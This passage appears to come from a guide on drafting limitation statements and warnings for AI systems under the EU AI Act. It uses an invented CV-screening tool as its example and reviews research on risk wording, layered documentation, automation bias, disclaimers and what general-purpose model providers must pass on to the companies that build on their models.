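European medicine leaflets use "common" for side effects that affect between 1 in 100 and 1 in 10 people. The systematic review *Regulatory Interventions for Package Inserts and Patient Medication Information* (Yang, Wang and colleagues, 2026) describes an experiment with 120 patients who took statins, a type of cholesterol drug. Patients who read "common" estimated the chance of a side effect at 34.2% on average, while those who read the equivalent number estimated 8.1%. For "rare", the estimates were 18.0% and 2.1%. *Words or numbers* (Büchter, Fechtelpeter and colleagues, 2014), a review of ten randomised trials, also found that words led people to overestimate the risk of side effects.

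A provider that can state a likelihood as a number should give the number alone, without a word describing it. In a trial with 339 people, adding a word to the number raised their estimates for every side effect tested.

These readers were judging the side effects of drugs. A recruiter reading about software may instead underestimate the risk, because "somewhat reduced accuracy" sounds mild, and a supplier could use it to describe an error rate of 25% compared with 7%. Giving the number is better whether readers tend to overestimate or underestimate.

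The provider also has to make clear what the number is a percentage of. In the test, the tool ranked 30 qualified applicants with long breaks too low. They were 25% of the qualified applicants with long breaks, 19% of everyone the tool wrongly rejected, and 1.5% of all 2,000 applicants. All three figures are correct, but a provider that wanted to reassure its customers would choose the last. The recruiter needs the first, because she has to decide how far to trust the tool for an applicant with a long break. "30 of 120 qualified applicants with a long break" is harder to misread than any percentage.

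If the provider expects trouble with French CVs but has never tested any, it has no number to report. It should write "Not tested. We expect errors because the grading scales differ." This is more informative than "accuracy may vary" and does not imply that anyone measured the errors.

### What comes first

Some readers never find the relevant sentence. Yang and colleagues report a study of three European medicine leaflets in which people found 75% of the topics they looked for and understood about 90% of what they found. The leaflets that American pharmacies must supply with certain drugs averaged 1,923 words in one audit, and patients answered about half of the comprehension questions correctly.

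Shorter documents are easier to understand. In a randomised study of 1,397 adults, readers of two one-page formats understood more than readers of a four-page guide, although they were no better at applying the information to a decision. However, a one-page version has to leave things out, and Article 13 requires the instructions to be complete. The provider can meet both needs by putting a short summary in front of the full instructions.

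For the recruitment tool, the first layer would be a message that appears when the recruiter tries to close the vacancy: "12 applications with career breaks are unread. The tool has not scored them." Wogalter and colleagues conclude that warnings work best close to the hazard in time and place. In one experiment they cite, 98% of people noticed a warning on the filing cabinet they were working with. The second layer would be a page with the few limitations that require the recruiter to act. The third, for auditors and the employer's buyers, would contain every group the provider tested, the methods and the statistical uncertainty.

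A summary does not make up for poor organisation in the rest of a document. Yang and colleagues describe an 80-person comparison in which people liked a summary section at the top of a leaflet but did not find or understand more information with it. Layout within each layer also matters. Wogalter and colleagues describe another experiment in which people found the symptoms of toxic shock syndrome faster in a bulleted list than in a paragraph.

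A provider can also use layers to hide an embarrassing limitation. To prevent this, the provider should rank the limitations by a rule before anyone discusses how the page will look. Yang and colleagues recommend ranking messages by what happens if the reader misunderstands them. For AI systems, the provider could then move an item up if the user would not notice the error, and down if the software already prevents it.

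By this rule, the warning about career breaks goes at the top of the recruiter's page, because the harm is serious, she cannot see it, and avoiding it depends on her reading the list. Poor scans cause even more errors, with 41% of qualified applicants wrongly rejected at 100 dots per inch, but the warning about them can go lower if the software refuses such files and returns them to her.

Groups with missing or inconclusive test results belong under their own heading. The tool wrongly rejected 4 of 25 people with vocational certificates from abroad. If the provider lists that group directly below career breaks, a hurried reader will assume the two findings are equally firm.

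### Text for people and fields for software

Most documents that AI companies publish about their systems are PDFs or web pages. *Blueprints of Trust* (2025), by Sidhpurwala, Fox and colleagues at the software company Red Hat, proposes a card that programs can read as well. Each known hazard gets a number, and the card records which version fixed it. In the paper's invented example, a health chatbot gives dangerous advice when users mention celebrity wellness trends. The company strengthens the chatbot's safeguards, and the next version of the card lists the hazard as ASH-2025-0142 with the date and the changes. The company's software could block the release of any version whose card lists a hazard without recording what anyone has done about it.

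Deployers could use such fields too. If the recruitment tool's card contains the condition "career break longer than 12 months" in a form software can process, the employer's applicant database could hold back rejection emails to applicants who meet that condition until someone has read their applications. Software couldn't apply a condition as vague as "some groups", so trying to fill in the field is a good test of whether a statement is specific enough.

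Filling in a structured card need not take long. In *PASTA* (Yang, Kim and Yoon, 2026), 12 practitioners took 28 minutes on average to complete one. A language model then compared each card with five sets of rules, including the EU AI Act, in under two minutes and for about $3, and its judgements were fairly close to those of human experts. But the language model can check only what the developer has entered. It can detect that the card gives no error rates for subgroups, but not that a rate is wrong or that the developer left out the group with the highest one. The rules can also go out of date. One of the five was Colorado's 2024 law, which the state repealed a month after the researchers presented their work.

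The recruiter still needs sentences, since Article 13 requires instructions that deployers can understand. A provider should produce the sentences and the fields from the same record, or one will eventually contradict the other. In *TechOps*, Lucaj, Loosley and colleagues (2025) designed documentation templates for the AI Act and interviewed 15 researchers, developers and other professionals. Most of them raised a similar worry, that if separate documents repeat the same information, somebody has to keep all the copies up to date.

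Lucaj and colleagues also recommend never altering a finished version of the documentation. Corrections go into a new version with a new date, and the old version stays in the archive. If an applicant sues over a rejection made in March, the court can then see which warning the employer had at the time. A web page edited in place would show only the current text.

### Model cards, fact sheets and instructions for use

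Companies already publish limitation statements in several kinds of document, and a statement that suits one kind of reader may not suit another. The best-known document is the model card. *Model Cards for Model Reporting* (Mitchell, Wu and colleagues, 2018) proposed one or two pages in nine sections, including intended use, test results for different groups, and caveats. The entry for out-of-scope uses was modelled on warning labels for food and toys. One example is "not for use on text examples shorter than 100 tokens", where a token is a word or part of one.

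This condition is excellent for a programmer, who can count tokens automatically, but an office worker would need it measured in words or lines. Mitchell and colleagues hoped that cards would also help policymakers and the people a model affects, but *"Model Cards for Model Reporting" in 2024* (2024) notes a concern that they suit practitioners and regulators better. A card also describes a model, whereas the recruiter uses a finished product with a screen, a shortlist and a button for rejecting people.

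IBM's FactSheets cover an AI service more broadly, including its safety, its security and where its components came from. According to Lucaj and colleagues, the FactSheets were inspired by suppliers' declarations of conformity, in which a manufacturer vouches that its own product meets certain requirements. The format suits a buyer who wants to hold the supplier to its claims.

Microsoft's transparency notes and Amazon's service cards are for customers who build products on the companies' cloud services. AWS's *Amazon Textract AnalyzeID*, the card for a service that reads identity documents, limits the service's intended use to US state driving licences and US passports. A clerk can quickly check whether a document is one of these. The card also lists conditions that make documents harder to read, such as wear, poor light and a hand covering part of the page, all of which the person taking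 the photograph can see.

Neither Microsoft nor AWS can describe the customer's finished product. Microsoft's *Characteristics, limitations, and best practices for improving accuracy* explains that the company cannot give one accuracy figure for every system that uses its face recognition software, because accuracy also depends on the camera, the surroundings and how people interpret the output. AWS's *Amazon Nova 2 Lite*, a card for one of Amazon's language models, advises customers to test the service on their own content for each use. A downstream provider that copies its supplier's limitations into its own manual therefore still needs to add those of its own product.

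| Document | Main readers | Purpose | Use for limitation statements |
|---|---|---|---|
| Model card | Developers choosing or adapting a model | Report uses, test results and caveats briefly | Good for technical conditions, less so for office or ward staff |
| IBM FactSheet | Buyers and reviewers of an AI service | Let the supplier vouch for its service | Good for purchasing decisions |
| Microsoft transparency note | Customers building on a service | Explain what the service can do and how to deploy it | Covers the component, not the finished product |
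| AWS service card | Customers building on a service | Explain intended uses and responsible design | Covers the component, and changes over time |
| Instructions for use | Deployers | Enable proper use and meet Article 13 | Covers the finished system, and deployers must follow it |

The other four are voluntary, as are most of the long system cards that developers of frontier models publish. Only the instructions for use have legal force under Article 13, so a provider cannot rely on a model card alone to disclose an important limitation. The provider can still base the instructions on the model card, rewriting each relevant entry for the recruiter.

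### A drafting checklist

The 488 questions that Punzi and colleagues wrote for providers of recruitment tools can serve as a checklist. Twenty-four of them concern the part of Article 13 on a system's characteristics, capabilities and limitations, and several of the others are useful too. The table paraphrases some of these questions and gives invented answers.

| Question | Answer for the recruitment tool |
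|---|---|
| Which circumstances could create a risk, in intended use and in foreseeable misuse? | Long career breaks, and employers who hide everyone below a chosen score |
| Is there a plan for handling each one? | A separate list for career breaks. The software no longer lets employers hide unread applications |
| How much work does the guidance create, and have deployers confirmed that they can do it? | About 45 minutes for a vacancy with 250 applicants. Six employers tried it |
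| How does the recruiter learn that a CV is from a group the provider has not tested, and what should she do? | The software cannot detect a disability. Let every applicant ask for a person to read the application |
| Which scripts, layouts and lengths can the software read? | German text in one column, up to six pages |
| Below what confidence is a result unreliable? | No threshold would catch the career-break error, because the tool is often confident when it is wrong |
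| Which inputs are prohibited, and how does the software detect them? | CVs in other languages and scans below 150 dots per inch. It checks each file and returns these to the recruiter |
| If two scores are too close to separate, how does the recruiter find out? | The software shows the applicants as tied |
| How will the provider add circumstances it discovers later? | A dated notice on the screen and a new version of the instructions |

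The question about workload is particularly good because answering it requires the provider to ask its customers. An instruction to "review all rejected applications" would look thorough in the manual, but reviewing 210 applications at three minutes each would take more than ten hours.

Many of the original questions are about whether the instructions include something, so a hurried employee could answer "yes" and point to "may be less accurate for some groups". The provider should require the sentence itself as the answer. It could then give that sentence and ten applications to a colleague who knows nothing about the tests, and ask her to pick out the applications that need special treatment. If she can't, a recruiter won't be able to either.

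After that, the provider should test the draft on intended readers and score each important message separately, because an average score can hide one that many readers misunderstand. Yang and colleagues describe a test of the label for an over-the-counter contraceptive pill in which at least 95% of participants understood each of 10 of the 11 main messages. Only 89% understood one of the most important messages, that women who have had a blood clot should not take the pill.

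Instructions with several steps need particular care. Researchers tested a label for naloxone, a drug that reverses opioid overdoses, with 710 people. Of these, 98% understood that they should give the first dose and 90% that they should call the emergency services immediately, but only 81% got the whole sequence right.

Yang and colleagues describe another test, in which at least 16 of 20 readers had to get each point right. The leaflet design recommended by the European Commission met this standard on 3 of 15 points, and a design based on research into layout met it on 8. The provider of the recruitment tool could apply the same standard by asking 20 recruiters, "You have read the top 40 applications. What must you do before you close the vacancy?" If fewer than 16 mention the list, the provider should rewrite the statement, or program the software so that nobody can close the vacancy until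 someone has read the list.

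## Whether warnings reach users and change what they do

A recruiter who understands a limitation statement in a test may not see it at work, where she has 250 applications waiting. Other people may shorten the statement, file it or replace it with something vaguer before it reaches her. If it does reach her, she may ignore it, or she may come to distrust the tool in general and overrule it when it is right.

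### From the provider's document to the screen

Most research covers only the last step, when a person sees a warning next to an output. The earlier steps are mostly routine office work. The table gives an invented but plausible example of what might happen to the career-break statement.

| Step | Who handles the statement | What it becomes |
|---|---|---|
| Instructions for use | The provider | "Before you close a vacancy, read every application on the 'Career breaks' list" |
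| Purchase | A buyer comparing three products | A tick next to "supplier discloses limitations" |
| Local policy | The HR department | "Recruiters remain responsible for fair decisions" |
| Training | A trainer with 45 minutes | "AI can be biased, so use your judgement" |
| Screen | The employer's applicant database | A ranking, without the list |

The recruiter ends up with the kind of general disclaimer that the provider worked hard to replace, even though nobody was dishonest. HR wanted one policy for all its software, and the trainer had other things to cover.

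An employer can easily lose the detail of a provider's statement when writing its policy. *Keeping an Eye on AI* (2026), a framework for planning human oversight, includes a worked example about software that scores recorded job interviews. The example describes the risk as "unfair discrimination of individual applicants or groups of applicants". An employer that copied this entry would have a policy but would not know whose applications to check. The same form has entries for the system's properties, inputs and outputs, where the employer could paste the provider's statement word for word, with the version number.

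Trainers may not understand the statement well enough to pass it on. *How Supply Chain Dependencies Complicate Bias Measurement and Accountability Attribution* (2026) notes that HR staff need both people skills and the technical skills to evaluate AI, and that recruiters already worry about opaque systems and inaccurate data.

The last row of the table describes the most dangerous case. The provider built the "Career breaks" list into its own screen, but many employers would import the scores into another program. That program might put the 15 applicants without a score at the bottom, where nobody would read their applications. Those applicants would be worse off than if the tool had scored them badly. The provider can prevent this by sending the words "a person must read this" instead of an empty score and testing how the common databases display them.

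A provider could telephone a few customers two months after installation to find out where its warning stops being passed on. If a hiring tool came with a warning about career breaks, the provider should ask a recruiter what she does about them, because the manager who bought the tool is more likely to remember the manual.

### Noticing, distrusting and relying selectively

A warning may get people's attention, reduce their reliance on the system overall, or reduce it only where the system is wrong. The third effect is the goal, but the first two are easier to measure.

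Asking people whether they noticed a warning is a poor way to find out if they did. In Todkar's survey, participants rated how much a disclaimer had influenced them on a scale from 1 to 5. The average was 3.26 with a banner at the top and 3.12 with no disclaimer, so participants reported being influenced by a disclaimer they had not seen.

Reducing a user's overall reliance on a system can do harm. Suppose 900 of a system's 1,000 outputs are right. Its user accepts 95% of the outputs and decides the rest herself, and her own decisions are right 80% of the time. A general disclaimer makes her more suspicious of every output, so she accepts only 85%. A specific warning names a condition that covers 80 outputs, 60 of them wrong. She decides those 80 herself and treats the others as before.

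| | Wrong outputs accepted | Right outputs rejected | Correct decisions |
|---|---|---|---|
| No warning | 95 | 45 | 895 |
| General disclaimer | 85 | 135 | 885 |
| Specific warning | 38 | 64 | 937 |

The disclaimer leads her to catch 10 more errors but also to reject 90 more correct outputs, and she still misses 85 errors. A hospital might accept this trade-off if missing a disease is far worse than doing an unnecessary check, but it should do so knowingly.

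When people cut their reliance on everything equally, the effect on accuracy follows a simple rule:

change in accuracy = fall in reliance × (person's accuracy − system's accuracy)

Here that is 10% × (80% − 90%), or a loss of one percentage point. By this rule, a general disclaimer helps only people who would do better without the system, and they may not need it. The rule also explains why almost any warning can look good in an experiment with a bad AI.

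### Telling people where a model errs

*Improving Human-AI Collaboration with Descriptions of AI Behavior* (Cabrera, Perer and Hong, 2023) tested specific warnings on 225 online workers. Each worker labelled 30 items in one of three tasks: spotting fake hotel reviews, classifying satellite images or identifying birds. Some worked alone, and some had help from a simulated AI that they believed was 90% accurate. Others had the same AI but also saw warnings on ten of the items. These ten belonged to two types of item that the AI labelled correctly only 20% or 40% of the time.

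The warnings helped most with two similar species of woodpecker. People who used the AI without warnings did worse on these birds than people who worked without the AI, because they accepted its mistakes. The warnings removed that loss. For fake reviews, the warnings made no significant difference on the reviews that carried them. People working alone judged only 56% of reviews correctly, so someone who learned that the AI was probably wrong still could not tell what was right. Warnings can help only if users can do better than the system on the cases the warnings cover.

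People who saw warnings also seemed to rely more on the AI where there was no warning. This is useful if the provider has found all the serious weaknesses, but if it has missed one, its honest warnings about the others may make users trust the system more where it fails without warning. The evidence for both effects is limited, since each group had only about 25 people and warnings did not significantly raise overall accuracy in any task compared with the AI without warnings.

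An earlier experiment tried to use examples to teach people when to rely on an AI. Mozannar, Satyanarayan and Sontag (2021), in *Teaching Humans When To Defer to a Classifier via Exemplars*, had 150 online workers answer questions about Wikipedia passages. A simulated AI was always right on some topics and always wrong on others. Fifty of the workers first studied nine examples chosen to reveal this pattern and wrote down a lesson after each.

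Of the 50 workers, 25 wrote the right lessons. Others concluded, for example, that the AI was "good at people" when it was good only at musicians. Workers with correct lessons later scored 62.8 out of 100, compared with 53.5 for the rest, though some of this gap may reflect who was paying attention. Even the workers with correct lessons often let the AI answer on topics where it failed, although their own notes were on the screen. If half of users misread a pattern this clear, a provider that knows when its AI fails should tell them outright.

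*Effective Human-AI Teams via Learned Natural Language Rules and Onboarding* (2023) combined written information about an AI's accuracy with practice. Participants looked for traffic lights in blurred photographs with the AI's help, after reading a card, much like a model card, that gave its accuracy on different kinds of picture. Those who had only the card and the AI scored 77.2%, about the same as people working alone (78.5%). Those who also practised on examples of each kind, with feedback and a written description, scored 82.6%. The same training did not help people answering exam questions with GPT-3.5, a 2022 language model, perhaps because the model's explanations often expressed uncertainty.

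### When the system expresses doubt

A language model can put a warning in the answer itself. Kim, Liao and colleagues (2024), in *I'm Not Sure, But*, gave 404 people eight yes-or-no medical questions. Most participants saw answers from a fictional AI search engine, which was wrong on half the questions. For some of these participants, half the answers began with a phrase such as "I'm not sure, but".

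People who saw only confident AI answers got 63.9% of the questions right, compared with 74.2% for people with no AI. First-person doubt raised accuracy to 72.8%. Impersonal doubt ("It's not clear, but") raised it to 67.9%, which was not a significant improvement. Because this AI was so often wrong, any loss of trust should have improved accuracy, so it is better to test the effect separately for the AI's right and wrong answers.

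Among people who saw first-person doubt, it lowered accuracy from 92% to 89% where the AI was right and raised it from 44% to 52% where the AI was wrong. The larger effect on wrong answers is surprising because the researchers had attached the doubt at random, so it gave no information about which answers were wrong. The likely explanation is that doubt led people to check other evidence. They reported searching the internet for 34% of the doubtful answers and 23% of the others. They may have overstated how often they searched, since participants said they had used the AI's linked sources about twice as often as they clicked on a link.

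The phrase that introduces an answer strongly affects whether people rely on it. In *Relying on the Unreliable* (2024), people relied on an answer 4% of the time when it began with "I'm not sure, maybe it's", 52% of the time with "I'm pretty sure it's", and 96% of the time with "I am certain it's". If a system uses the first phrase for answers that are usually right, people will reject most of the correct answers along with the wrong ones.

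### General disclaimers and their disappearance

Chatbots have become less likely to include a disclaimer that they are not doctors. For *A Systematic Analysis of Declining Medical Safety Messaging in Generative AI Models* (2025), Sharma, Alaa and Daneshjou asked models released between 2022 and 2025 500 common medical questions, three times each. The share of answers with a disclaimer fell from 26.3% for the 2022 model to 0.97% for the 2025 models.

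The 2022 figure comes from a single model, OpenAI's GPT-3.5 Turbo, but the rate also fell among OpenAI's models alone, from 26.3% for GPT-3.5 Turbo to 16.5% for GPT-4 and zero for GPT-4.5. For questions about medical images, the paper reports a fall from 19.6% to 1.05%. The 1.05% is hard to reconcile with the paper's results for individual models. Google's Gemini 2.0 Flash gave disclaimers on 69% of chest X-rays and over a quarter of the other images, and a plain average of the four 2025 models is about 10%. All of these models are now old, and the researchers tested them through the API, so a permanent notice on an app's screen would not have counted.

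Sharma and colleagues counted only statements that the model was not a medical professional or not qualified to give medical advice. They left out advice to see a doctor, which is more useful than "I am an AI" because it tells the patient what to do. The old disclaimers were also often missing where patients most needed them. GPT-3.5 Turbo included them in 80.7% of its answers on mental health but only 0.3% of those on drug safety and interactions, where a wrong answer can also be dangerous.

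Companies may be dropping disclaimers for commercial reasons. In O'Donnell's *AI companies have stopped warning you that their chatbots aren't doctors*, the MIT researcher Pat Pataranutaporn suggests that companies competing for users do this to win trust: "It's increasing the usage." Another possible reason is that the models improved, since those that read the images more accurately gave fewer disclaimers. That may be reasonable where a model has become more accurate than the person asking, though not for the cases it still gets wrong.

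The disclaimers may not have provided much safety. *To Rely or Not to Rely?* (2024) tested several ways to curb over-reliance on a language model's advice. These generally made people rely less on good advice as well as bad. Only a disclaimer improved people's choices about when to rely on the model, and only for questions from the LSAT, the American law school admission test. TechRepublic's *AI Chatbot Warnings May Not Stop Hallucinations, Researchers Say* (2026) reports that a June research review also found warning labels to be a weak safeguard.

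Some evidence does support warning users about AI error. *Warning people about the risk of AI error* (Vicente and Matute, 2026) reports three experiments in a medical setting in which such warnings made people less likely to adopt an AI's biases. Warnings can therefore help, but a company that restores the old disclaimer to every answer should not expect much from it. Sharma and colleagues want disclaimers that adapt to the seriousness of the question, which is closer to a limitation statement.

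### Doctors and recruiters

Experience helps professionals resist bad AI advice, but even very experienced ones can be misled. *Augmentation or erosion?*, a review of AI and clinical reasoning, describes an experiment in which 27 radiologists read 50 mammograms with suggestions from what they believed was a new AI product. The first ten suggestions were all correct, to build trust. When a later suggestion was wrong, accuracy fell from 79.7% to 19.8% among inexperienced readers and from 82.3% to 45.5% among very experienced ones. Twelve of the last 40 suggestions were wrong, far more than a hospital would tolerate, so the experiment shows how strongly people follow such advice but not how often they would make mistakes in practice.

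*Cognitive reshaping and resurgence of humanness*, another review, reports that people defer to an AI more when its output is harder to verify. It also reports that explanations from the AI do not reliably help and can increase trust in wrong advice. A warning about over-reliance is therefore weakest when the system fails to raise an alert, because the user has nothing to check.

General training in AI does not remove the problem either. *Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians* reports a 2025 trial with 44 doctors in Pakistan, all of whom had taken a 20-hour course that included critical evaluation of AI output. They diagnosed six written cases and could consult ChatGPT's recommendations. For half the doctors, the researchers had planted errors in the recommendations for three of the cases. Those doctors scored 14 points lower on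 average than the others across all six cases. If the errors did not affect their scores on the other three cases, they lost about 28 points on the flawed ones. The trial had no group without the course, so the training may still have helped.

A warning tied to the individual case worked better. *Mitigating Automation Bias in Physician-LLM Diagnostic Reasoning Using Behavioral Nudges* (Qazi, Ali and colleagues, 2026) tested 72 doctors with AI training on six cases, again with serious errors in three recommendations. Half the doctors also saw ChatGPT's accuracy on a standard test and, for each case, a red, amber or green light with an accuracy rating produced by three other language models. These doctors scored 7.6 points higher than the other half (95% interval 1.4 to 13.9).

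This is the most encouraging result for warnings at work, but the average combines cases with good and bad advice, so part of the effect may come from greater caution overall. The result also does not show whether the light or the accuracy figure made the difference. The light will fail when the other models make the same mistake as ChatGPT.

In *No Thoughts Just AI* (Wilson, Sim and colleagues, 2025), 528 people chose between equally qualified men of different races for 16 jobs. According to the University of Washington's *People mirror AI systems' hiring biases, study finds* (2025), they picked white and non-white candidates equally often when they had no AI or a neutral one, but favoured whichever group a simulated AI favoured. TechRepublic's *Recruiters Follow AI's Biased Hiring Recommendations 90% of the Time, Research Says* reports that even people who rated the AI as poor shifted their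 choices by nearly 50 percentage points in some conditions. An employer whose recruiters say they are sceptical of the tool therefore still knows little about how they use it.

A better tool may make some users less careful. *Human, Algorithm, or Both?* (2026) describes a study in which experienced recruiters did worse than inexperienced ones when both had high-quality AI, a pattern known as "falling asleep at the wheel". The experienced recruiters benefited more from a weaker tool, presumably because they kept checking it.

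### When and how to deliver the warning

A provider can put a warning next to the output, explain it to users beforehand, make the software require a check, or have users form their own judgement before they see the output.

| Method | Evidence | Main cost |
|---|---|---|
| Warning next to the output | Higher scores for doctors in the trial by Qazi and colleagues, but no benefit in the traffic-light task | Time in every case, and fatigue |
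| Training beforehand | 5.4 points on traffic lights, nothing on exam questions | Hours per person, again for each new recruit and each changed weakness |
| Forced check | Does not depend on memory, but none of these experiments tested it separately | The time to check, and resentment if checks are frequent |
| Own judgement first | On questions the AI got wrong, people without it scored 65% and people with it 33%, in the experiment by Kim and colleagues | Doing the task by hand |

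A warning at the moment of use doesn't rely on people's memory, but it can slow them down without helping them. In *Effective Human-AI Teams via Learned Natural Language Rules and Onboarding*, some participants saw advice next to each output on whether to use it. For people who had already practised, the advice increased the time per photograph by more than a quarter without improving accuracy. On the exam questions, people who got the advice without any practice took six seconds longer per question and scored 69.8%, compared with 75.0% for people without the advice, although the difference in scores could be due to chance.

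*Humble AI in the real-world* (2025) presents a tool that shows recruiters the ranks an applicant might hold and how likely each one is, instead of a single rank such as 60th. This would stop a recruiter from giving much weight to the difference between 60th and 65th place. It would not help applicants with career breaks if the tool gives them low ranks with high confidence. Recruiters in a focus group also found gaps in the design.

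Forced checks are the natural choice for a known, serious weakness, but users can complete them without reading anything. A recruiter who has to open the 15 applications on the list before she closes a vacancy can open them all in 15 seconds. The provider could ask her to enter each applicant's years of relevant experience, which takes a moment but is hard to do without reading the application. The provider should reserve this check for very few conditions, or recruiters will learn to type any number.

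People are least likely to be swayed by a wrong answer if they make their own judgement before seeing the tool's output, but doing this every time loses most of the time the tool would save. A recruiter could instead judge just 20 randomly chosen applications before she sees the ranking. That takes about an hour per vacancy, and after 20 vacancies the employer has 400 independent judgements to compare with the tool's. Unlike the other methods, this comparison can reveal a weakness that the provider doesn't know about and so can't warn users about.

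For the career-break problem, a forced check on the list and an occasional random sample would probably help more than any amount of warning text. Training is still worthwhile because a recruiter who knows why the list exists is less likely to click through it without reading it.

### Alert fatigue

When people see the same kind of message all the time, they begin to ignore it. This is called *alert fatigue*, and it arises because people correctly notice that most warnings are false alarms for the case at hand.

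Suppose the recruitment tool showed "This score may be wrong" next to every applicant. A recruiter who fills 20 vacancies a year would see the warning 5,000 times, and the tool would wrongly reject 8% of the qualified applicants. If the warning appeared only for applicants with long career breaks, she would see it about 300 times, and the tool would wrongly reject 25% of the qualified ones. That is a large improvement, but the warning would still appear next to the other 75%, whose scores are correct. It should therefore state the 25% rate, so that she doesn't take a run of correct scores as proof that the warning is out of date.

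Each warning makes users slightly more likely to overlook the others, so Cabrera and colleagues recommend limiting warnings to failures that are common or serious. Removing a warning once the problem is fixed is just as important and easier to forget.

### What the draft standard on human oversight covers

Providers may soon have to test for automation bias, the tendency to follow a machine even when other evidence contradicts it. According to StandICT.eu, the European draft standard on human oversight, prEN 18229-3, is intended mainly for organisations that supply AI systems, in any sector. DIN's published contents list for the draft gives only headings and page numbers.

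One clause, "Automation bias and human factors", has two parts, on awareness of the bias and on testing for it. Testing goes beyond the wording of Article 14 of the AI Act, which refers only to enabling people to remain aware of the bias. Given how the trained doctors fared, testing would be a real improvement. But both parts fit on a single page, so they can hardly prescribe a detailed method, and the headings do not show whether testing is required or suggested.

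Other headings in the draft concern the path from provider to user. They cover training material for the people who oversee a system, the time they have to react, and "overload and conflict". A clause on oversight measures that the deployer carries out has parts on conditions for use, notifications, and "limitations on residual risk", which may restrict how much risk a provider can leave for its customers to manage. The instructions for use have their own clause under documentation.

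The draft is stricter about remote biometric identification, such as recognising people from camera images. Its headings there include technical prevention of unreviewed outputs and mechanisms to keep reviewers independent. A recruitment tool's provider could adopt both ideas without waiting for a standard to require them.

The provider could also run its own test. It could give two groups of recruiters the same 30 applications with the tool's verdicts, six of which it knows are wrong, and show only one group the limitation statement. If the statement cuts acceptance of the wrong verdicts from 75% to 50%, the provider needs about 58 independent decisions on wrong verdicts in each group to have an 80% chance of detecting the difference. Ten recruiters per group would supply 60 decisions, but one person's decisions tend to be similar, so 20 recruiters per group would be safer. The provider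 would also need to count how many of the 24 correct verdicts each group accepts. If the statement reduces that number just as sharply, it has only made recruiters more suspicious of the tool in general.

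## Limits of general-purpose models and agents

So far, the recruitment tool in these examples has used a scoring model that its provider trained and could retrain. A company could instead build the tool on a large language model from Anthropic, OpenAI or Google. It would then have to write the instructions for use even though it didn't train the model that reads and scores the CVs. The model's developer may not know that anyone uses the model for hiring.

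### Why the failures are harder to list

Epic knew that hospitals would use its sepsis model to predict sepsis, so Epic could look for the conditions in which those predictions fail. A *general-purpose model* can perform many tasks, and other companies build it into products its developer has never seen. A developer that wanted to check 200 tasks in each of the EU's 24 official languages would have 4,800 combinations to test. Testing each combination on 300 cases, roughly the number needed to detect a 5-point gap in the recruitment example, would require 1.44 million cases with reliable answers.

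A model's success at one task gives users only weak evidence that it will succeed at another. A model may explain employment law well but make mistakes adding up the years in a CV, even though people assume that someone who can do the first can also do the second.

The wording of a request also affects the model's answer. In the study of paired CVs described earlier, the answer format and the order of the CVs alone made one group look much less likely to be selected. The provider of the recruitment tool can write and test one *prompt*, the instructions that go to the model with each CV, but nobody has tested the questions that a recruiter types into a chatbot herself.

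Any finding may also go out of date quickly. Google DeepMind's list, *Model cards*, shows at least seven Gemini cards published or updated between 26 August and 5 November 2026. A new version can be better on average but worse at reading German CVs. The tool's provider should stay on a fixed version where its supplier offers one, and repeat its subgroup tests before switching.

### What the model's developer must pass on

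The AI Act's separate rules for general-purpose models have applied since August 2025. Under the Act's *Article 53*, a model provider must give documentation to companies that intend to build the model into their AI systems. The documentation must enable these companies to have "a good understanding of the capabilities and limitations" of the model and to meet their own duties under the Act. The provider may still protect its trade secrets.

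The European Commission's *Annex XII* lists the minimum contents, including the model's intended tasks, the kinds of system it can go into, the acceptable use policy, the release date, the size and architecture, the formats and maximum length of inputs and outputs, the licence, and the type and origin of the training data. The annex does not cover limitations or test results. Evaluation results go in a second set of documents, which the model provider must show the Commission's AI Office and national authorities on request.

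Article 53 seems best read as requiring a company both to send the minimum contents and to give downstream providers a good understanding, so a downstream provider can argue that a company that sends only the minimum has not done enough. But only the minimum contents are easy to check, so a cautious company will make sure to include them and may stop there.

Models are exempt from these duties if anyone may freely use, modify and share them and their weights (the numbers learned in training) are public. The exemption does not cover models powerful enough to pose what the Act calls systemic risk. A downstream provider that chooses a small open model may therefore get no documentation, but it can examine the model directly and keep the same version for as long as it likes.

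The European Commission's *Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI Models Transparency Chapter* (2025) presents the duties as a form. Crosses show whether each item is for the AI Office, national authorities or downstream providers. The form has no field for known limitations or test results, although Punzi and colleagues write that the code encourages model providers to record known limitations.

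Two fields come close to requiring the model provider to name unsuitable uses. One covers the model's uses, and the other covers the kinds of system it can go into. But the provider may describe either what is suitable or what is unsuitable in each field, so it could complete both without naming any unsuitable use, though it must also link to its acceptable use policy if it has one.

The code partly makes up for this by letting downstream providers request more information. A model provider that has signed the code must supply what a downstream provider needs to understand the relevant limitations or to comply with the Act. It normally has 14 days to answer and may protect its trade secrets. A general question about the model's limitations will probably get a general answer, so it is better to ask for something specific, such as error rates on scanned German documents for the version in use.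 However, the chapter does not expressly require the model provider to measure those rates if it has never done so.

Signing the code is voluntary. The signatories listed on the European Commission's page *The General-Purpose AI Code of Practice* include Anthropic, Google, OpenAI, Microsoft, Amazon and Mistral, but not Meta or Alibaba. xAI signed only the chapter on safety and security. Companies that did not sign the transparency chapter must still comply with Article 53, but they can show compliance another way, and a downstream provider cannot hold them to the 14-day deadline.

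### What the builder of a recruitment tool lacks

Punzi and colleagues worked through the hardest version of this problem, a recruitment tool that uses another company's closed model to read CVs, score applicants and produce the shortlist. The tool's provider does not train the model further but is still responsible for showing that the whole system meets the Act's high-risk requirements. The table combines some of Punzi and colleagues' questions with the fields of the code's form. The last column gives tests or arrangements that the tool's provider could use instead.

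| What the tool's provider needs to know | What the form gives it | What it can do itself |
|---|---|---|
| Which languages and countries the training data covers | Nothing. This field is for authorities | Test CVs in each language it plans to support |
| What the developer did about bias in the training data | Nothing. This field is for authorities | Compare scores for pairs of CVs that differ only in a career break |
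| How often the model is wrong about a given group | No field | Run its own subgroup test |
| Which parts of a CV determine the score | No field | Remove one part at a time and see how the score changes |
| When the model's behaviour will change | Names of the versions, but no advance notice | Fix the version by contract and rerun the tests before any change |
| How long a CV can be | The maximum input size | Check whether accuracy falls before that limit |

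The first two rows are the most frustrating, because the model provider has the information in writing and an authority can read it. A downstream provider could ask for it under the 14-day rule, since the provider of a tool that ranks German applicants needs to know how much German was in the model's training data.

The problem in the third row is less serious than it looks. Even a generous model provider could not supply an error rate for applicants with career breaks, because the rate depends on the downstream provider's prompt, the job descriptions and how the software extracts the text. The downstream provider would have to measure that rate anyway. But it cannot reproduce the model provider's experience of where the model tends to fail, which would help it decide which tests to run first.

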